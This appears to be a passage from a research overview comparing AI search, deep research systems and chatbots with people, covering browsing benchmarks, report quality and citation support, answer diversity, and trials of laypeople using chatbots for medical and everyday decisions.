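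The team gave five people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, 12 minutes per task, about as long as deep research systems typically took. The test covered 50 tasks, ten from each of five difficulty levels. The levels were based on the AI systems' earlier results. At least one system had completed each Level 1 task, and none had made any progress on the Level 5 tasks.

The table gives average completion rates in per cent for the people, and for the strongest and weakest system of each type.

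| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 12 minutes | 47 | 40 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 22 |
| Deep research: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 47 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 33 |
| Deep research: o4-mini | 63 | 34 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 23 |
| Simple search tool: GPT-5 | 80 | 58 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 29 |
| Simple search tool: o3 | 46 | 42 | 21 | 5 | 0 | 23 |
| Operating a browser: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78 | 31 | 16 | 5 | 3 | 27 |
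| Operating a browser: Qwen-VL-Max | 17 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Several agents together: o3 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 28 |
| Several agents together: Qwen3-235B | 17 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The people didn't fully complete any task. Nine of the 20 systems tested, including all four deep research systems, had a higher average completion rate than the people, ten had a lower rate and one tied. Most of the nine systems' lead comes from Levels 1 and 2, which isn't surprising because the team defined these levels by the systems' own successes.

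The people's scores fall just as steeply from level to level, even though human results played no part in defining the levels. Here, unlike in HyperBrowseComp, tasks that were hard for the systems were also hard for people with limited time. This may be due to the length of the tasks, since finding and comparing figures for ten banks takes many steps for both people and systems.

The VeriGUI Team regards people with enough time as close to perfect, because people produced the reference answers. They spent one to two hours on each task, and reviewers then checked their work. But those people could hardly score badly against an answer key they had written themselves. The key also contains an error. In one of the team's worked examples, the reference answer for an intermediate step says the *Lusitania* sank in 1906, when it sank in 1915, though this doesn't affect the final answer, the *Vasa*.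 A fair test of unhurried people would give a new group two hours per task.

These results suggest that the better systems of 2025 did better than an educated person given 12 minutes, and probably much worse than one who worked carefully for two hours. K-BrowseComp and HyperBrowseComp tested newer systems, so the 2025 results shouldn't be taken as a measure of current ability.

### How a model's search goes wrong

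Models often find relevant pages and then make poor use of them. The VeriGUI Team had GPT-5 sort the errors in each system's answers. For the deep research system based on o3, 63% of the errors were wrong facts, 30% were missing items, and only 3% were failures to find the information at all. For most of the systems that operated a browser, missing items were the most common problem. When asked about the most expensive oil paintings sold each year, one system included Andy Warhol's *Shot Sage Blue Marilyn*, which is a silkscreen print.

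Lee and colleagues followed individual searches to see where they went wrong. The model often settled on a plausible candidate before checking it against the whole question. In one case it had to identify a television drama and then find a song from its soundtrack. It began with the clues about the song, chose the wrong drama, and then searched only for songs from that drama. Its answer was a real song with supporting evidence, so it would look convincing to anyone who didn't check it against the original clues.

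Models also lose track of conditions. One question was about a Korean pop group, with clues about a competition before its debut, its members' nationality and its albums. The model searched for each clue but never narrowed the results to groups that met all of them. It answered Winner, which didn't meet the condition about albums. The right answer was Ladies' Code. A person might avoid this mistake by listing the candidates and crossing off any that failed a condition.

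Longer chains add another risk, because each step depends on the answer to the one before. One question led from a drama to an actress, then to a political event in the year she won an award, then to a university in the region where it happened, and finally to a line of the university's song. The model never identified the region. It put the remaining clues into one broad search, found a better-known university song, and quoted a line from that.

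A user can catch many of these errors by checking the answer against each condition in the question separately. Asking whether the answer seems right is less useful, because a wrong answer usually meets most of the conditions.

Weaker systems, at least, also stop searching too soon. The VeriGUI Team found that agents often made only a few searches before answering, and that they typed full sentences into the search engine where a few keywords would have worked better. In K-BrowseComp, the Korean model A.X-4.0 averaged fewer than two searches on the questions it got wrong. Stronger models searched more on the questions they got wrong. GPT-5.5, for example, averaged 9.2 searches on those and 7.1 on the ones it got right.

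Some failures are purely technical. Aji and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.7 Flash inside OWL, a program that divides a search among several agents. A timeout or another breakdown ended 93 of the 423 attempts, and each counted as a wrong answer, whereas a person whose browser crashes can reopen it and keep searching.

### Are these comparisons fair?

Testers make a test hard by removing easy questions, and the result depends on who found them easy. Suppose people and a model each answer half of 200 questions correctly, and their successes are unrelated. If the tester keeps only the 100 questions the model got wrong, the model scores 0% and people still score 50%. People appear much better only because of how the tester chose the questions. The small overlap in HyperBrowseComp suggests that real tests can come fairly close to this example.

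Lee and colleagues filtered K-BrowseComp's AI-written questions in this way, keeping a question only if GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview both failed it, which left 100 of 268 candidates. GPT-5.5's lead over people was 14 questions on the human-written sample but only 3 on the AI-written one. The filter may explain part of the drop, but the AI-written questions are also longer and more often about science, and some of them may have suited people better.

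The same bias can't explain GPT-5.5's lead of 15 to 1 on the human-written questions. If anything, those questions were biased against the model, because the question writers were encouraged to test their drafts on chatbots with web access to make sure they were hard. But the writers also started from an answer and worked backwards to clues with many possible matches. That favours a searcher who can read many pages quickly, and half an hour gives a person little time to do so.

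HyperBrowseComp's filter removed 77 of the original 500 questions because models had answered them without using the web. Removing them makes sense for a test of searching, but an ordinary user also benefits from what a model already knows. If Gemini 3.7 Flash had answered all 77, it would have scored 42% on the original 500, compared with 32% on the filtered set. The authors also made their questions harder as they learned where models were weak.

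In K-BrowseComp, the search limits also differed. People had a time limit but could search as often as they liked, while GPT-5.5 could make only ten searches. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of raising this limit to 20 on two weaker models, using 100 questions. Gemma 4's score went from 29% to 28% and K-EXAONE's from 12% to 16%. The extra searches helped these models little, but they might help GPT-5.5 more.

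The choice of search tool can change which model scores higher. When each model used its own company's search tool, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 32% on HyperBrowseComp and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19%. When both used Exa, an outside search service, GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 27% and Gemini fell to 22%. If Gemini's score on the 30 questions that people tried had fallen in the same proportion, it would have solved about nine of them, and the people, who solved 15, would have appeared clearly better.

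Hard puzzles are also a poor sample of what people ask. Aji and colleagues describe their test as a stress test that doesn't always reflect everyday searches. GAIA's questions had to have answers that didn't appear in plain text anywhere on the internet, and K-BrowseComp's had to be ones that a direct search wouldn't solve. These rules exclude questions answered on the first page of results, such as when a museum opens. They also favor the person or chatbot that handles long chains of clues better, which may not be the one that answers simple questions better.

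Everyday questions can be difficult because they leave out details, and these tests deliberately remove that difficulty. Every test question has one correct answer, and its writer adds details until no other answer fits. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some of GAIA's questions sound unnatural, and that a real user would leave details out. Someone who asks how long a passport takes to renew may not mention which country issued it, whether it has expired or when they want to travel. A helpful friend would ask, but a test that marks one short answer as right or wrong gives neither people nor models credit for doing so.

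## How do long research answers compare with those that people write?

Marking a short answer takes seconds, but a report is harder to mark because it has no single correct version. Two good reports on how five countries treat a flat left to an unmarried partner could cite different laws and have few sentences in common. A report could also get nearly everything right and still be bad because it gets wrong a deadline that makes the partner lose the flat.

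Graders therefore check whether a report's statements are true (correctness), whether it includes the facts, studies and views that matter (coverage), and whether each cited source backs up the statement it is cited for (support). They also check whether the report relies more on strong evidence than on weak, such as a court ruling over a forum post (weighing of sources), and whether its wording lets the reader tell how likely each statement is to be wrong (honesty about uncertainty).

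A report can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might give the right tax rate but cite a page that doesn't include it, or accurately quote a false statement from an outdated guide.

The method of grading matters too. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of deep research systems, uses checklists that experts write for each question. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), three people with PhD-level training scored each report from 1 to 10 on breadth, depth and overall quality, and the testers averaged the scores, which hides how far the three disagreed. Comparing two reports side by side seems to detect differences in quality better than grading each one alone. *CompareDR* (2026) tested whether automatic graders could recognise how deliberate revisions had changed a report's quality. A grader that compared the versions directly scored 64.2%, against 37.8% for one that rated each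 version separately.

### From question to finished report

A deep research system usually runs language models many times, with a different job each time. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe how the leading open-source systems divide the work. For the inheritance question, the steps would look roughly like this:

1. A model turns the question into a plan, perhaps with a section for each country and a comparison at the end.
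2. The system sends queries to a search engine and collects the pages that come back.
3. A model shortens those pages into excerpts and summaries.
4. Another run combines the excerpts into notes with citations.
5. A main model, the orchestrator, assembles the notes into a report. In one system, MS-Agent, a separate model first writes each chapter.
6. The orchestrator rereads the draft and edits it, often more than once.

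Each run works from what the earlier runs pass on, so the model that writes the final sentence about Portuguese law may have been given only a note based on a summary of a page about the law. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to the children's game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line.

OpenScholar (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) is a system that answers scientific questions using 45 million research papers, cut into passages of 250 words. One program finds passages close in meaning to the question and adds results from the web and a catalogue of papers. Another compares each passage with the question and keeps the most relevant. A language model then drafts an answer and writes up to three comments on the draft, for example that it covers only one type of experiment. If something is missing, the system searches again. The model revises the draft comment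 by comment, then checks that every statement that needs a citation has one.

Selecting relevant passages improved OpenScholar's citations more than revising its answers did. With GPT-4o as the language model, its citation score on computer science questions was 39.5 out of 100. The score fell to 31.0 without the comments and revisions, and to 22.9 without the program that selects the most relevant passages.

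### What the early tests measured

In September 2024, before OpenAI released deep research, *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents* (Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips, 2024) tested models on the kind of work that analysts do for clients in finance and consulting. The tasks included listing the Chinese laboratories that had trained very large AI models and tracing a claim to its original source. Half of the score was for the final answer and half was for completing the steps of the agent's best strategy. A partly completed step earned a third of a mark. An agent that completed two of four steps, partly completed a third and gave no usable answer would score 0.29 out of 1.

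Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview did best. GPT-4o-mini mostly searched for the first idea it generated, much like an ordinary person who stops at the first official-looking page. The test compared models with one another and with the authors' own solutions, so it has no human baseline.

OpenAI's published evaluation of deep research, from February 2025, doesn't include grades for people's reports on the same tasks either. Specialists judged that the tool had automated several hours of difficult manual investigation. OpenAI also warned of small formatting errors in reports and citations, and said that the tool invented facts less often than its other ChatGPT models did at the time. A year later, it let users restrict searches to websites they trust, which leaves users to do part of the judging of sources.

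In *QUEST* (2026), four people blindly ranked reports by newer systems on 100 tasks, considering readability, insight, completeness and how well each report followed instructions. OpenAI's deep research, now running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had an average rank of 1.83 out of 4, ahead of Google's at 2.09. The ranking shows which reports these people preferred, but not whether the citations were accurate or whether a person would have written a better report.

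### Reports against human writers

Comparisons with human writers give conflicting results. Asai and colleagues had 12 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers answer 108 questions in their own fields, spending about an hour on each. Sixteen scientists compared these answers with the models' answers, and nobody judged answers to their own questions. The scientists preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o in 70% of comparisons and the human answer in 23%, with the rest ties. They preferred GPT-4o without search to the human answer in 32% of comparisons.

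Graders preferred OpenScholar mainly for its coverage. Its answers with GPT-4o were also 2.4 times as long as the human ones, which could have impressed the graders. But when Asai and colleagues cut 50 of them to about 330 words, close to the human average, graders still preferred them or rated them equal to the human answers in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full versions.

A bigger concern is that the graders spent an average of five minutes on each comparison, which is enough to see that one answer covers more ground but hardly enough to check its sources. Their ratings of the human answers also depended on the alternative. The published differences imply that they rated about 84% of the human answers useful when the alternative came from GPT-4o alone, but only about 58% when it came from OpenScholar with GPT-4o.

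In 2024, a good system's answers already had better coverage than those of a junior researcher who spent an hour on a question in their own field. That is well above the level of an ordinary person who has looked something up.

More experienced writers did better. For *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) recruited ten specialists with an average of 21.9 years of medical experience. Each wrote a 200- to 300-word summary with citations on one clinical question. Three language models answered the same ten questions using a system that searched medical papers. The specialists then graded the summaries without knowing who or what had written them, skipping the question they had answered themselves. The 200 assessments took more than 120 hours, or about 36 minutes each.

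| Average score out of 10 | Specialists | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

The graders, who were experienced specialists, chose a fellow specialist's summary as the best of the four in 26 of 50 cases, about twice as often as expected by chance. They correctly identified which summary the specialist wrote in 32 cases and mistook a model's summary for the specialist's in the other 18.

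Sonnet's correctness score was practically the same as the specialists'. On a short, well-defined clinical question, even this older model made about as few visible errors as someone with two decades of practice. Its usefulness score was 0.8 points lower, but 50 assessments are not quite enough to rule out chance. Graders valued details such as doses, good references and judgement drawn from practice. The system had access only to the abstracts of papers, which leave out some of that detail.

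The least favourable results for models come from *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 105 researchers who had written AI papers compared literature reviews in areas they knew. A literature review summarises the research on a subject and explains how the studies fit together. The researchers saw two drafts side by side, without knowing which came from a person, and made about 3,000 judgements. Models won 23% of the decisive comparisons with human drafts on overall usefulness (208 of 904).

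Zhao and colleagues turned the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If the human drafts have a rating of h and a system has a rating of m, the system's expected share of wins, counting a tie as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^((h − m)/400)).

| Quality | Human drafts | Highest-rated system | Its expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 1787 | 1633 (GPT-5.2) | 29% |
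| Support for claims | 1566 | 1537 (GPT-5.2) | 46% |
| Structure | 1503 | 1322 (GPT-5.2) | 26% |
| Suggestions for research | 1522 | 1323 (Sonar Deep Research) | 24% |
| Overall usefulness | 1669 | 1449 (GPT-5.2) | 22% |

GPT-5.2's drafts supported their claims almost as well as the human drafts did, but were far behind on structure. Graders wanted a review to sort studies into categories that explain how approaches relate, but the models' drafts often read like well-organised bibliographies. A small trial in biology found the same pattern with larger gaps.

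These results are easier to reconcile if we consider how much work the people did. OpenScholar was compared with people who spent an hour on a specific question. In *LitReview Arena*, experts wrote drafts that had to organise a whole area of research, on topics drawn from widely cited surveys. Zhao and colleagues don't report how long the experts spent writing, so we can't plot the result against human effort. The systems also differed. Open Deep Research, which was designed for long reports, came much closer to the human drafts on a subset of topics. Its ratings there imply that it would win about 39% of comparisons overall.

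The reports are structured like the work of a diligent research assistant who has found most of the right papers but doesn't yet know the field well enough to explain how they fit together. People who use the free version of a chatbot may get worse results. *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* found that free versions wrote text about eye medicine that lay readers could mostly understand, but it was less accurate, thorough and organised than experts' writing.

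*Deep Research Agents* (2026), an overview of medical uses, describes a review by OpenAI's tool that non-expert readers could hardly tell from a human one. AI graders can be even worse than non-experts at judging such reports. When Zhao and colleagues had a Qwen model grade the same kind of comparisons, it gave GPT-5.2 a rating of 2490 and the human drafts 310, reversing the experts' ranking. Two AI graders agreed with each other about three-quarters of the time, probably because both favored polished writing. Other models agreed more closely with the experts, but an unchecked AI grader's scores alone are little evidence that reports have reached human level.

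### Do the sources support the report?

Even leading systems often make claims without support. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each stage of three open-source systems and checked them against the material that stage had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the material didn't support it or if it had lost the citations it needed.

Models that handled one page at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sentences. When a model in Nvidia's system, AI-Q, summarised several pages together, the rate rose to 62%. In the note-taking stage, 47% to 71% of sentences contained mistakes. For the orchestrator, the rate was 17% in MS-Agent, 31% in AI-Q and 93% in TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model throughout.

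These rates are for each stage, and some bad notes never reach the final report. In AI-Q's finished reports, 84.7% of the errors came from the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were invented content, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The figures are approximate because an AI model did the checking, and its verdicts matched people's on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

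Audits of commercial products have also found high rates of unsupported statements. *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors* reports on DeepTRACE, a test that checked answers to 303 queries statement by statement. Between about a quarter and nearly half of the statements from AI search tools lacked support. In one deep research configuration, the figure was 97.5%. A reader couldn't have confirmed those statements from the sources listed, though they weren't necessarily false.

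The comparison with people is more favourable, as Asai and colleagues found that OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of the PhD students and postdocs. The same study shows how much searching helps. Without it, 79% of the papers GPT-4o cited in computer science and 95% of those it cited in biomedicine didn't exist. OpenScholar's own trained model cited no invented papers in either field. A system built around a library of papers can therefore cite sources as accurately as a junior researcher, whereas many general systems are closer to someone who is writing up another person's notes and has lost track of the sources.

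Checking can use up much of the time that a report saves. Suppose a report makes 80 cited statements and 16 of them lack support. At two minutes each, checking them all takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. Checking ten at random takes 20 minutes and has about a 90% chance of finding at least one unsupported statement, which can warn a reader that the report is unreliable. But it will find only two of the 16 on average, too few to correct the report.

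Hirsch and colleagues told one orchestrator to avoid information without a citation and, in a separate trial, gave it excerpts from the original pages instead of another model's notes. These simple changes raised the share of adequately supported claims by 5 percentage points without making the reports worse.

### Choosing between sources and admitting doubt

A page can fully support a statement and still be a poor source. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades the sources themselves on qualities such as accuracy, objectivity, freshness and whether someone is accountable for the page. A researcher who knows a field makes many of these judgements from memory, for instance that a trial was too small or that a later study overturned its result.

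Models are weaker at judging which sources matter most. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had Claude rate papers for relevance and write a three-page review of the best ones. The review looked competent at first, but Claude had struggled to tell stronger studies from weaker ones and hadn't given priority to the most relevant sources. OpenScholar's graders likewise noted that it sometimes cited outdated or less representative papers. In this respect, the reports resemble the work of a skilled generalist who can read a paper but doesn't know its reputation.

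Instructions can supply some of the missing judgement. Lozano and colleagues had a headache specialist refine their system's instructions so that it favoured stronger types of study and cited original research instead of reviews. Sonnet's good results therefore came partly from the specialist's advice about what to read, which an ordinary user wouldn't know to give.

There is less evidence about how well models express uncertainty. The studies by Asai, Lozano and Zhao and their colleagues didn't grade this separately, so they can't show which kind of researcher the reports resemble in this respect. Lozano and colleagues cite an earlier test based on systematic reviews, in which models did worse than human experts and were often overconfident. In the Korean search test, GPT-5.5's stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether its short answers were right. A confident tone isn't good evidence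 that a report's author, human or machine, has weighed the doubts.

### Do chatbots offer a narrower range of information?

Each answer about an event may be adequate, but if a million people ask about it and get nearly the same facts, most of what is known about it goes unread. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by researchers at the University of Copenhagen, measured how much the information varies across answers from 27 language models. The team asked each model about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests per topic.

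They used another model to split the answers into about 70 million separate claims, then grouped claims that meant the same thing. If p is the share of claims in each group, the variety of the answers is

D = exp(−Σ p ln p),

where the sum runs over all the groups. Four equally common claims give D = 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and three others make up 10% each, D is only about 2.6, because most answers repeat the same thing. This lets D count rare claims without giving them as much weight as common ones.

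For comparison, Wright and colleagues collected up to 40 web pages from a simple Google search on each topic. The pages had an average D of 3110, compared with 2621 for GPT-5, the most varied of the models, so the search results were 18.7% more varied. The University of Copenhagen's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5's answers as at least 18.7% less varied, but by these averages they were about 16% less varied. The true gap is probably larger, because the pages captured a smaller share of the variety available on the web than the answers captured of the variety each model can produce.

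Larger models gave less varied answers. Medium-sized models had a D of about 910, with small ones about 219 higher and large ones about 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more and so return to the same familiar claims. Letting a model read web pages before answering had a much bigger effect, raising D by about 657. Newer versions also gave more varied answers in every model family except Qwen, and GPT-5 showed one of the largest gains.

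Greater variety isn't always better. A small model that gives five different wrong dates for the same event will appear more varied than a large one that gives the right date every time. The comparison is also between many answers and many pages, and few people read that many of either. Someone who opens the first two search results might well see fewer claims than someone who reads one long report.

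The missing variety includes knowledge recorded mainly in languages other than English. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about topics tied to eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims represented the English articles significantly better for five of the countries, and the local-language articles significantly better for none. The requests were in English, as many foreign users' requests would be. Answers about a Brazilian or Russian historical event resemble those of a researcher who has read widely in English but seldom consults local sources.

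## Does a person with a chatbot get better answers than a person with a search engine?

Someone testing a model gives it the complete question and marks the reply. A user at home has to decide what to ask, which details to mention, and how much of the reply to believe. Someone with stomach pain may leave out its exact position because they don't know it matters. If the chatbot offers three possible explanations, they have to choose between them without medical training.

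To find out whether chatbots help, researchers therefore have to compare groups of people who are given a chatbot with a control group who aren't. They assign people to the groups at random and give every group the same problems. The control group uses whatever its members normally would, so it represents the ordinary person who has done some research. If the people with a chatbot do no better than the control group, the chatbot hasn't helped them, even if it would score 95% on its own.

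### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this kind on medical self-assessment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and balanced the groups to resemble the national population. Each participant worked through one or two of ten scenarios as though they were at home. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

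Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition they thought relevant. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors had listed the plausible conditions without knowing the intended answers.

Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it replies). The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

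| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these chatbots | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| Control group | just under half | about the same as chatbot users |

The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions. Its odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which puts its success rate a little under 50%. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they chose what to do. Most people in every group chose wrongly, usually by underestimating how urgent the problem was.

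The 60-point gap between the models and their users is probably somewhat inflated. An answer counted as right if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave more chances to be right. People named only 1.33 on average, and the models may have named more when they worked alone. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, because every answer had to be one of five options. On that measure, GPT-4o alone beat its users by at least 20 points, while Llama 3's lead over its users was small enough to be due to chance.

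The team concludes on its web page about the trial that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". That is fair for working out what might be wrong, but the team found no clear difference on the more important question of where to seek care. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. Someone with a real headache can notice something new when the chatbot asks about it, whereas a participant can only reread the scenario. Real patients may try harder than people paid £2.25, or they may be too frightened to think clearly.

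### Where the right answer got lost

When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In the transcripts of their conversations with users, they mentioned one about 69% of the time. No group of users put one in their final answer more than 34.5% of the time.

Let s be the share of conversations in which a relevant condition comes up, and k the share of those in which the user includes it in their answer. If users had no other source of right answers, their success rate would be

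s × k.

With s at 0.69 and a success rate of at most 0.345, k is at most one half. So even when the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, users left it out at least half the time. If a more knowledgeable model raised s to 1 and k stayed the same, people would still succeed at most half the time, hardly better than the control group did without a chatbot.

Users had trouble recognising the right suggestion. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions users put in their answers, 38.7% were right, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

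The earlier drop, from 95% to 69%, happened partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In only seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which made a narrow reply more likely.

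Two people given a scenario about a bleed around the brain described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, which could have been fatal. Only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is one of the main warning signs of this kind of bleed. A doctor would have asked the other person about it. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes one of the researchers, Adam Mahdi, as saying that nobody knows why such small changes in wording altered the advice so much, but the missing detail may explain it.

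The chatbots also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Some users caught such errors and redirected the conversation, but another said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The Oxford conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best. The closest thing to a repeat is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial with 6,360 participants that finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's trial listing, researchers randomly assigned people to use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine to work out what illness they might have and what care they needed. The results don't seem to have been published yet. A new trial would be harder to interpret because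 search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results.

Trained users seem to benefit much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the control group. For a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can tell whether a suggested diagnosis fits, so they would avoid much of what went wrong in Oxford. The trial doesn't show that an ordinary person would gain as much.

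A model can also make up for a user's inexperience by asking better questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested this in a Google app offered to 5,960 American adults. Some got a basic chatbot, and others got one of two versions designed to guide them step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about equally safe. Users of the guided versions were more likely to feel prepared, though that doesn't mean they had the right information. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so it can't show whether either kind is better than a search engine.

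Tests without human users suggest that newer models are better at asking for the information they need, though still far from reliable. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gave 32 models a clinical case and made them request further facts one at a time. More recent models did better, but the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 68.1% overall. All the models were weakest at weighing one possible diagnosis against another. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which uses simulated patients, even models of the GPT-6 generation relied on the patient to volunteer important information. When one patient asked GPT-6 Sol to keep to the point, it complied but also stopped gathering information.

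Chatbots also do worse on follow-up questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used questions that patients had asked doctors on an internet forum. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question in a conversation but 16.2 points lower on the second, and only 41.2% of its answers were fully correct.

None of these tests can replace a trial with people. Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results in a given scenario did not predict how well real people would name conditions in it. Exam scores were also a poor guide. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario.

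### What an audit of answers can't show

In a June 2026 Irish Times column, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026), the doctor Muiris Houston reported that a fifth of the answers in a test were "highly problematic". The test was an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, published in BMJ Open.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a February 2025 test in which researchers put 250 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. By this standard, 30% of the answers were somewhat problematic and 20% were highly problematic. No chatbot gave a fully accurate list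 of references.

People who ask a chatbot about their health may get bad advice less often than the audit's figure of one half suggests. The researchers worded their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers, so the result depends heavily on the mix of questions. The audit also has no control group, and someone who typed the same questions about stem cells into a search engine might well have found a clinic selling the treatment.

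People also have to believe an answer before it can harm them. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people for *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 30 had followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the research, points out that another study showed chatbot answers could mislead people but didn't measure whether anyone had got the wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment.

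The audit could equally overestimate how well users would do. It rated half the answers as unproblematic, but the Oxford participants often received a right answer and failed to use it. The audited answers were also written at a level suited to college graduates, and the researchers' questions didn't accidentally leave out symptoms, as a patient's might.

Many users wouldn't notice the difference between a good answer and a poor one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors rated replies to patients' questions and found clear differences between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in accuracy and completeness, but ten people without medical training rated all three about equally highly. The groups are small, but the result fits what happened in Oxford. The chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey were cautious about following advice, yet only 12 of the 63 had checked it against another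 source, again a lower rate than for search engines.

The same limits apply to tests of newer products. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians to test ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. A real patient who is struggling to breathe may call an ambulance whatever the service recommends, while another may describe the problem so mildly that the service does even worse.

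### Shopping, evenings out and jet lag

Medical scenarios are harder and more stressful than most of what people look up. Spatharioti and colleagues tested a more everyday task in a randomised experiment first released in 2023. People researched and compared products with either a traditional search engine or a search tool based on a language model. Those with the language model finished faster and typed fewer, longer queries. Their decisions were about as accurate as the search engine group's when the model's information was right, but many relied on it even when it was wrong and did worse. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting of doubtful statements helped people catch the errors.

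Those models are now outdated, but two experiments from 2026 look at similar choices. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had residents of New York and New Jersey choose from several thousand events on the ticket site Ticketmaster. Some used ordinary filters and a search box, some used only a chatbot, and some had both. To give participants a reason to choose well, Allu and Kagan gave some of them tickets to the event they had picked. They also measured how much money each person's choice was worth to them.

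People with only a chatbot did worst. Those with both tools valued their choice about 22% more, and those with filters about 12% more, though the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. Chatbot users also took 26% longer. Without a menu, they guessed which events were available and often asked for ones that weren't. Because they had spent their effort writing requests, they tended to take one of the first suggestions. People who already knew which artist or team they wanted did just as well with the chatbot.

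That may explain why chat saved time in one experiment but took longer in the other. Comparing two products is a well-defined question that fits in one message, whereas finding a good night out requires seeing what is on offer. Replacing an older model with GPT-5.4 didn't significantly change the results. Like the Oxford figures, this suggests that the model's knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. However, the experiment measured how much people liked their choices, so it provides little evidence about finding facts.

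In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately 261 people each answered one of three health questions, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. One group had plain search results. A second also saw an AI summary, which the researchers had designed to give the wrong answer when someone asked the question directly. A third had the same summary plus a chatbot that coached them in checking sources but didn't answer the health question.

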